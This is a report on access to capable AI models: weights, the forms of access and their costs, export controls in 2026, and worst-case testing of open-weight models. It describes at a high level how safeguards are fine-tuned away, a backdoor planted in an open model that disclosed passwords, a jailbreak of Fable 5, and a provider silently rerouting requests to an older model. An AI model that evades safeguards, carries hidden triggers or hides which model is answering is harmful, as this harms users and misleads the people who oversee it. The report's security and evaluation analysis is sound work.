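# Giving smaller states, research institutes and small firms access to capable AI models: weight security, misuse and staged release

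## Model weights, forms of access and the risks of each

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from a panel from over 30 countries, estimates that training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Anyone else who wants to use such a model has to send questions to the computers of a company that has trained one, or run a copy of that company's model themselves. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses them, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

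A smaller state does not train its own leading model but may want one for its ministries, hospitals or network defence. A research institute wants to use a model for science or study the model itself. A small firm wants to build a product on somebody else's model. For all three, most of the risk depends on what the developer hands over and what it keeps.

### What a model is made of

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of numbers that holds what the model has learned. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405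 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Running a model, called inference, means loading that file into the memory of suitable chips and passing the user's text through the network, which produces its answer piece by piece. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the Llama model needs eleven Nvidia H100 processors, or twelve to handle the longest texts it can accept. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two reduces the number to eight, possibly with some loss of quality. At about $25,000 a processor, that comes to between $200,000 and $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. These are early-2025 prices for a model that newer ones have since overtaken, so only the order of magnitude matters. Making a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, equipping a machine to run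 it costs perhaps a few hundred thousand, and copying it costs almost nothing. This is why weights are worth stealing and why a published model spreads so fast.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a chosen set of examples. For instance, a hospital could fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing than the original training, and it changes the weights, so anyone who can fine-tune a model can make its behaviour better or worse.

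Distillation also uses further training, but the examples come from another model. A developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student", usually a smaller model, to imitate them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published distilled versions of its R1 model, and the one with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer. The student's developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights.

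A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by removing dangerous material from its training data. Others sit around the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, limits on the number of requests, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that wraps several models in an interface, filters and other software. Someone who receives only the weights gets the model without the system, so they can run it without the outer safeguards. With enough fine-tuning they can also undo the inner ones, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

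### From public chat to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. This scale is more useful than a simple split between open and closed, but it mixes forms of access with a timetable, since a model in staged release can pass through several of the other levels. Solaiman treats gating (admitting only approved users) as a separate choice, which a developer can combine with hosting or downloads. A later scale, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023), separates gated from non-gated downloads.

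For somebody deciding what to give a recipient, it is more useful to order the forms by what the recipient ends up holding.

| Form of access | What the recipient holds | Who can monitor use | Who can correct faults | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Answers | Provider | Provider, for all users at once | Provider |
| Programming interface | Answers, delivered to the recipient's own software | Provider | Provider, for all users at once | Provider |
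| Trusted access | Answers, including ones the public cannot get | Provider, which has also vetted the user | Provider | Provider |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from a variant trained on the recipient's data | Provider, which can inspect the training data too | Provider, perhaps variant by variant | Provider |
| Protected copy on the premises | A locked file on the recipient's machines | Recipient; the provider only if the design reports back | Provider supplies a fix, recipient may have to install it | Provider, if the lock needs its continued permission |
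| Gated download | The weights, under a licence | Recipient | Recipient | Nobody reliably; the developer can turn away new applicants |
| Open weights | The weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody |

Public chat and the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another, differ mainly in who uses them. A chat user is a person typing, while an API user may be another company's product with its own customers. Both run on the provider's machines, so the provider can log requests, cap them, block an account or replace the model. For example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Monitoring is less reliable when customers leak their API keys, the passwords that software uses, or have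 them stolen, because the provider then attributes someone else's requests to the customer.

Under trusted access, the provider hosts the model and checks users' identity and purpose before giving them capabilities it withholds from the public. The weights stay on the provider's machines, so it can end an arrangement that goes wrong. But it cannot be sure whether an approved user is sharing a screen or login with someone it would have rejected, a problem Solaiman noted with gated access generally.

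With hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples and the provider trains a private variant on them. This can weaken safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore objects to restricting open weights, arguing that if customers can fine-tune the safeguards out of a closed model through the provider's own service, restricting downloads does not fix the underlying weakness. The premise is sound, and it is a reason not to treat hosted fine-tuning as safe by default. But open weights are harder to control. A provider that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training data (though a determined customer may disguise it), monitor how the customer uses the variant, and delete it, whereas it cannot delete a variant that someone has made on their own hardware.

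A protected copy is stored on the recipient's premises, with safeguards meant to stop the recipient from reading or moving the file. Hardware locking ties the model to certified machines. Split deployment keeps some of the network's layers on the developer's server, so the recipient cannot run the whole model alone. Casper and colleagues doubt both methods in their current form, because locking needs specialised hardware that poorer developers may not be able to afford, and a split model is slow, since the two sides must exchange data at every step of an answer. Attackers can also reconstruct the hidden layers if there are few of them, and it is not well understood how much harder this becomes as more layers are hidden.

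Some developers control access through a review and a contract. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a family of three models. The smallest (5 billion weights) is open to anyone, while the larger two are available through a managed API or, in select cases, as licensed copies for organisations that pass a review of their security and policies. A copy protected only by its licence is in effect a gated download.

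Model weights can leak even when downloads are gated. Solaiman called gating a useful barrier but an unreliable technical mechanism once people can download the file, because researchers share things within their own circles. Hosting a model before publication does not guarantee containment either. In 2022 the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked before publication, 12 days after the company let people use the model on hosted machines. Licence terms are also weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

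Anyone can download open weights without applying for access. Many people who use an open-weight model never download it, however. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, which argues for more such releases, points out that any company with servers can offer the model as a service. That company can monitor and block its own customers but cannot control anyone else's copy. Recipients who run the model themselves take on duties that a provider would otherwise carry, including checking that the file is genuine. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and one rented processor. When triggered, the altered model disclosed a project's passwords. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recipients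 to check a cryptographic signature before they test anything else, because tests of behaviour cannot establish where a file came from.

### Releasing a model and making it usable

A recipient may have permission to use a model but still be unable to benefit from it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which determines whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which depends on what people need in order to use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware, electricity, price per request), technical usability (interfaces, tools, the skill to run the model) and utility (whether the model's abilities fit the user's purpose). Utility depends partly on which languages a model supports. The documentation for Llama 3.1 listed eight languages, while DeepSeek v3's listed more than fifty, including Amharic, Lao and Zulu.

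An institute without a dozen expensive processors, or the money to rent them, gains little from the published weights of a very large model, so publication alone does not give it access. A closed model with a simple chat window can reach more ill-intentioned people than an open one that takes an engineer to set up. Solaiman's talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025) mentions the man who bombed a Tesla Cybertruck in January of that year and had used ChatGPT. The barrier of cost and skill is a poor safeguard, however, because it falls whenever somebody compresses a model, distils it or builds a convenient interface for it.

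### Why publication cannot be reversed

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. These measures work because the model runs on the host's own machines. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, and its holder can copy it without loss, pass it on, alter it or store it for years.

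A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model after publishing its weights can take the file off its own site and ask platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, to do the same. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users. It does little to stop a motivated user, who needs only one surviving copy on another site or somebody's disk. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the original. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it had no equivalent way to recall gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at over 3 million a month.

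Many recipients want a local copy of a model because the developer cannot recall it. A local copy also stays the same from one year to the next, does not depend on an outside company, and lets them keep sensitive data on their own premises.

### Five risks

Weight theft means copying the weights of a model that its developer meant to keep private. The thief can then use the model as freely as someone who downloads open weights, but the developer has taken none of the precautions it might take before publishing. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Each extra site that holds a copy gives thieves another place to steal it from, and sites differ widely in how well they resist theft. RAND, a research organisation, grades this resistance in five security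 levels.

Misuse is harm that a person with access to a model causes with it, whether that person is a vetted recipient, a recipient's employee, or anyone who has downloaded the model. Some misuse is well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred, but they warned against reading that as evidence of safety, since capabilities were rising quickly.

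A customer can copy a hosted model through its answers, by collecting them in bulk and training a second model on them. This is distillation without the provider's consent. The copy will probably be less capable than the original, but the copier owns it and can run it without the provider's filters and account checks. All hosted forms of access carry this risk, including trusted access, where the answers may be worth more to a copier.

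Recipients bear the risk of losing access. A provider can raise its prices, change the model without notice, retire it, or stop serving a country, and a hospital or ministry that has built its work around the service then has to find another. This risk is highest with hosted access and lowest with a full local copy, roughly the reverse of the order in which developers worry about misuse.

Unequal protection is the gap between those inside an access programme and those outside it. Admitting fewer recipients lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risk of unequal protection. If a provider gives a model that finds software flaws only to vetted companies and governments, they can repair their systems early. Others run much of the same software and may face attackers who have obtained a comparable model by theft or from an open release. Solaiman and colleagues warn that blocking whole regions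 can also leave their people behind in technical skill.

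## Choosing a form of access for a state, an institute or a firm

Whoever decides on access should first describe the work specifically enough that someone could test a model on it. For example, "Translate asylum files from Lao without sending them abroad, and carry on for a month if the supplier stops" states the task, a limit on where the data may go and how long the work must continue without the supplier. "Sovereign AI" is too vague to test. The decision-maker can then consider the forms of access in order, from public chat towards open weights, and choose the first that meets the requirements.

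Since a provider can widen access later but cannot recall weights, it is safer to give too little access at first than too much. But recipients may find out what they need only once the service has stopped, so the description of their needs should cover a bad month as well as an ordinary one.

### States

A ministry needs only a programming interface and a contract for much of what it does with a model, such as drafting letters or summarising reports. It may need more for continuity, local data, local languages or cyber defence.

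Continuity planning depends on how long the work can wait. A statistics office can lose its model for three weeks and catch up afterwards, but an emergency dispatch centre cannot. Two hosted models from providers in different countries, with the office's software tested on both, protect against most commercial failures. They do not protect against a cut cable or a dispute with both countries. For those cases, the state needs model weights on machines it controls. The local model can be weaker than the hosted ones, as long as it keeps the essential part of the service running until they are available again.

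If the law forbids data to leave the country, an organisation cannot use a provider abroad. Even where the law is looser, the provider's terms may be a problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defends the American developer's rule of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study and stop attacks on the model's safeguards. A health ministry may be unable to accept that. It could still avoid running a model itself if a domestic company hosts an open-weight model in the country, or if a developer agrees to place a protected copy on the ministry's premises.

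Poor support for a local language is a stronger reason to want weights, because the state may have to train the model further on local text. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists regional and national projects of this kind, including Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. It also notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Hosted fine-tuning may be enough if the provider offers it and the state is willing to leave the resulting model on the provider's machines. The state should first test the newest hosted model on a few hundred real documents, because that model may already be good enough.

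Cyber defenders want the strongest model available, since attackers may have it too. Only a few vetted staff need it, so trusted access suits them well. It falls short when the provider's filters block legitimate work or when somebody cuts the service off. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, mentions a volunteer software maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in his own program. An open-weight model can serve as a backup in such cases. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and reports that it scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 for Fable 5, though it trailed at turning flaws into working attacks. If these figures hold up, the open model is strong at finding flaws, which is the work defenders most need it to do.

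### Research institutes

Hosted access is enough for an institute that uses a model as a tool, such as to write analysis code or sort through papers, much as it is for a ministry drafting letters. The institute's needs are different if it studies the model itself.

A researcher studying how a model arrives at an answer has to read, and sometimes alter, the values that pass between its layers, which do not appear in its text answers. Such work requires weights or a host willing to run the experiment, but it rarely requires the weights of the largest model. A small open-weight model on one rented processor may be enough to study how networks store facts. An institute testing a particular closed model for safety, however, cannot substitute another model. RUSI's research found that such evaluators need deeper access as models grow more sophisticated, while the EU's code of practice calls on developers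 to provide "appropriate access" without defining it.

Reproducibility is the clearest argument against relying on a hosted model, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes an extreme example. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it passed requests that looked like attempts at distillation to an older model, Opus 4.8, without telling the user. Researchers protested, and on 11 June the company made the switch visible. Anyone who ran an experiment between those dates may have measured the wrong model without knowing it. Running a model from saved weights, with the same software and settings, prevents this. For less exacting work, a dated model version and a complete log of questions and answers may be enough, as long as the provider keeps that version available.

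Whether an institute needs a model's weights for fine-tuning depends on its purpose. A laboratory that only wants a model to classify its microscope images can let a host do the training, but one that studies how training changes a network needs the weights from before and after.

### Small firms

Small firms have the weakest case for holding weights. With a hosted model, they pay only for what they use, not for idle machines. Much of what they call customisation is good instructions plus the firm's own documents, which software can attach to each question without changing the model. Hosted fine-tuning covers much of the rest.

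Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights give businesses control over deployment, data handling and operating costs. A small firm can get some of this control without owning a machine by renting an open-weight model from a hosting company. If the host raises its price, the firm can move to another that serves the same file. It should check that the new service is equivalent, however, because a host may offer less than the model's full capacity. Featherless' *zai-org/GLM-5.3* (2026) offers the model with room for about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), whereas *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, gives its full capacity as over a million.

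Hosted access does not work for a small firm if its product must run without a connection or if its customers forbid outside processing of their data. It may also become the more expensive option if the firm's usage is very high and steady.

### What it takes to run GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3* (2026), by Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of models, puts GLM-5.3 at 744 billion weights, while the file's metadata gives about 753 billion. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means it contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them, about 40 billion weights' worth, for each token. This saves calculation but not memory, because the sub-networks needed for the next token aren't known in advance, so all of them have to stay loaded.

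At two bytes each, 753 billion weights take up 1,506 GB, close to the 1,508 GB that Cornelißen reports for the full-precision version. Z.ai's standard release uses one byte per weight and takes half as much space. Compressed versions round the weights more coarsely still. The smallest is labelled "1-bit", but at 217 GB it averages about 2.3 bits per weight, because the method rounds some parts of the network less coarsely than others.

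| Version | File size | Bits per weight | Smallest practical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest compressed | 217 GB | 2.3 | Workstation with 256 GB of memory |
| Medium compressed | 467 GB | 5.0 | Workstation with 512 GB, with little to spare |
| Standard release | about 750 GB | 8 | One server with eight Nvidia H200 processors |
| Full precision | 1,508 GB | 16 | Two such servers, or one with eight larger B300 processors |

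The server layouts come from vLLM and from *GLM-5.3*, the guide for SGLang, a rival program. All of these machines also need memory for the text they are processing, so vLLM recommends eight of the newer B200 processors for the model's full capacity of a million tokens.

Compression lowers a model's quality. Unsloth reports about 76% "top-1 accuracy" for the smallest version, which for compressed models usually means how often the model's first choice of next token matches the original's. A mismatch may not be an error, since several tokens may fit. But one bad choice can break a program or a long chain of reasoning, so a recipient should test the compressed version on its own tasks rather than rely on scores that Z.ai measured on the full model.

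Running the model locally can also be slow. Unsloth ran the smallest version of GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture, on a 256 GB Mac Studio at about 21.6 tokens a second. That is comfortable for one person reading along, but a software agent would need almost 13 hours to write a million tokens, and a ministry with hundreds of users would have a queue. More memory doesn't guarantee speed. On Unsloth's download page, a user with two workstation graphics cards and 512 GB of ordinary memory complained of very poor performance.

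Cornelißen puts the price of a 512 GB Mac Studio at just over 10,000 euros. A proper server costs far more. At the $25,000 per processor that Solaiman and colleagues assumed for the older H100, eight processors cost $200,000, not counting the rest of the server, electricity and staff. NVIDIA's instructions for serving the model from a cluster start at sixteen processors, or $400,000 at the same price. Both sums are rough because the H200 is a newer chip.

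Suppose a firm has 50 employees, each of whom has the model read a million tokens and write 100,000 on each of 250 working days a year. Featherless lists $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, presumably per million tokens, the usual unit. The firm would then pay about $17,500 a year for input and $5,500 for output. At $23,000 a year, the processors alone would take nearly nine years to pay for themselves, and they would be obsolete long before that. Buying becomes cheaper only when many more people share the machine or automated work keeps it busy day and night.

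Staff may cost more than the processors over the machine's life. They have to install the model, repair faults, apply security updates, and do the monitoring that a provider would otherwise do. A research group that can tolerate a weekend outage might manage with part of one engineer's time. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five employees, because a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, before holidays and illness. Renting the processors, for which companies such as Spheron publish instructions, avoids the cost of buying them and of a machine room, but the renter still needs an engineer, and the rental company can end the lease.

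Downloading GLM-5.3 is therefore no use to a firm that owns only office laptops, a ministry without a machine room, or an institute whose one workstation has 64 GB of memory. They may do better with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller related model with 320 billion weights. According to Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, compressed versions run on machines with 102 to 128 GB of memory.

### The cut-off of June 2026

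In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their systems. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

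At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's statement of 12 June describes the suspension as already under way, but Chatham House's commentary *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates it to the next day. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

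The order was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic and the government disagree about how much this mattered. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. A senior official blamed the way the company had responded to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Even if Anthropic is right, that would not have protected its customers, because the order took effect before anyone had settled the technical facts.

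On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100, citing an anonymous source who spoke to Reuters, and notes that the government had not revealed how it chose them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, objected to the government "picking the customers". At about the same time, OpenAI had to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request.

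The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. According to 9to5Mac's account of the department's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for foreign Glasswing partners. The European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks, but lost it within days.

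A foreign hospital that used an older Claude model lost no access in June, and one that used Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 if its software allowed that. Cyber defenders outside the United States fared worst, because they had the most use for the model that was unavailable longest. For states, the episode makes trusted access look less dependable where they most want it. Better identity checks will not fix this, because if Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have cut off only the foreigners and kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, already advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on the nationality of their AI users.

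### Where American and Chinese limits stand

A state outside the United States could download a Chinese model instead, but on 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own export limits. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft in the newsletter ChinaTalk, finds that exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion weights, or a place among the world's top ten. In October no published Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, but four had reached the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The top-ten test could cover many more models, because the draft names no ranking body and counts factors such as usage and training efficiency.

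Accounts of the draft differ on the size threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) ties it to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger security or the economy, but ChinaTalk does not mention that condition. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure and government systems. It also promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI. The proposal does not cover technology that is already public, so GLM-5.3 remains available, but its successor may need a licence.

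The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal. One part took effect at once and requires exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies until the final list appears. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says it is not yet settled which activities they must register. Companies have already begun to change what they publish. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*,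 argues that Beijing is making clear it can stop the release of open models but has not yet done so. That seems a fair reading, since the draft leaves so much to official discretion.

The United States has ended its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its general control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the previous administration introduced the general control in January 2025 and that a Commerce Department rule removed it, effective 19 November 2026. The same rule tightens the supply of chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI processors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that in the first five countries, recipients with headquarters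 in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. A ministry in Jakarta that wants to run a Chinese model may therefore need American permission to obtain the hardware.

The American order in June interrupted hosted services, while China's draft targets weights and, Shivam reports, would not affect services over the internet. A state can partly protect itself against both by using a hosted model for daily work and keeping a downloaded one in reserve on hardware it already has. However, the downloaded model will become outdated, and there is no guarantee of a newer one to replace it.

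### The arguments for open weights and for hosting

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, bases its case for openness mainly on power. If a few companies decide who may use the best models and which questions those models answer, they gain power over everyone else, and a government can use safety rules to punish a company that displeases it. Open weights take those decisions away from the companies. Users outside the rich countries can adapt a model cheaply to their own needs, scientists can repeat each other's work, and many outsiders can look for faults that one company's staff would miss. A country with its own copy can keep defending its networks when a foreign supplier or government withdraws access.

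Stimson also argues that restriction gains little time. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and concludes that an open model with Mythos's abilities will exist within a year. It says governments should use that time to repair software and strengthen defences, but the US administration has proposed cutting $700 million from its civilian cyber-security agency. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

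Anthropic's case for hosting starts from its belief that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. It expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats them broadly. It therefore tries to limit what each bypass can do or make it take a lot of resources, and it watches for successful bypasses and shuts them down. In June it trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5, it could apply the filter to every user at once, whereas an attacker with published weights would have left it out.

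The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, for every customer. The episode is evidence that a host can correct a model quickly, but not that the correction prevented any harm, since Anthropic considers the original flaw minor. The larger difficulty is that a host able to withdraw a model from an attacker can also withdraw it from a hospital. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for admitting users in tiers, but its complaint is about who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded users have. A provider could answer much of this with published rules, notice periods and a right of appeal, though none of them would bind a government that invokes national security.

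The argument for dispersed power is weaker for recipients who cannot run the models. Publishing GLM-5.3 gave power to anyone with a server and an engineer, which includes many universities and hosting companies but few small ministries. Ministries that cannot run the model still gain a choice of hosts. Stimson's point about time is harder to dismiss, but a delay of six to nine months helps if defenders use it, and helps more if the model would give attackers new abilities. Only tests of the particular model can show whether it would.

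## Testing what a model could do in hostile hands

A developer that hosts a model can test the version its customers will use, but one that publishes the weights also has to test altered versions, because a determined attacker will probably modify the model first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier open-weight releases because their developers reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the released version.

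A test before publication needs five steps: choose the threats and attackers, test the model as shipped, test it with safeguards removed and dangerous skills trained in, compare the results with what attackers already have, and decide whether to publish. The same test helps a government that wants to place protected copies of a model in hospitals or institutes, since it gives some idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

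### Choosing threats and attackers

OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested the open-weight model gpt-oss for the first two. They left out the third because the model was not close to a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

Choosing which attacker to test for is harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single server; professional teams that can fully retrain a model; and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. Testing for each group separately would be a mistake, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users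 to download. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

To test gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch, which is a sensible upper limit because anyone who could would have little need of gpt-oss. But imitating such an attacker may cost more than a small developer can afford, which is a reason for public institutes to run these tests.

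### The model as shipped

Testing the unaltered model is still worthwhile because most users will not change it, and many hosting companies will serve it as released.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran such a test on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage. It did so even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit, a program that turns a software flaw into an attack. Its refusals probably depend on malicious wording, which a dangerous technical task need not contain. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the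 American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Testing only the shipped version of a model can understate its capabilities, because the model may refuse to answer. As shipped, gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests for this reason. After further training, it scored above the expert level, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20%.

### Removing safeguards and adding dangerous skills

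Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two gpt-oss models, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in each dangerous field, using OpenAI's own training methods, and did not publish the resulting weights.

For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser, then tested it on four sets of questions. For one new set, scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. The researchers compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. At that level, a model gives novices meaningful help in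 creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It remained below human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. In these, the altered model was roughly level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight rival, when using a browser.

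To test how well gpt-oss could carry out cyberattacks, the researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. This raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 broke into any of the five small simulated networks in the tests.

The extra training achieved so little partly because the original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach, which training on more hacking puzzles does not fix. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but much less so about later models, because developers work hard to fix these weaknesses.

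Attackers can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That may be feasible for someone searching open-source code on their own machine, but hundreds of attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

A real attacker might get more out of the model than the study did. The researchers used little training data, which included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model simple tools and did not retrain it on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. But they also did not give the rival open models the same treatment, so they understated what attackers could already do and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

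OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used the results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach the "High" level in either field, and an internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The company also asked whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that on most tests some open model already scored as well or nearly as well, and it published the weights.

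### How far open models trail closed ones

The comparison with existing models needs an up-to-date baseline. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of the gap between open and closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap as the number of months between the release of an open model and that of the closed model that performs about as well.

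AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 separate tasks, ranging from work a technically minded novice could do to eight tasks for people with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the same tasks.

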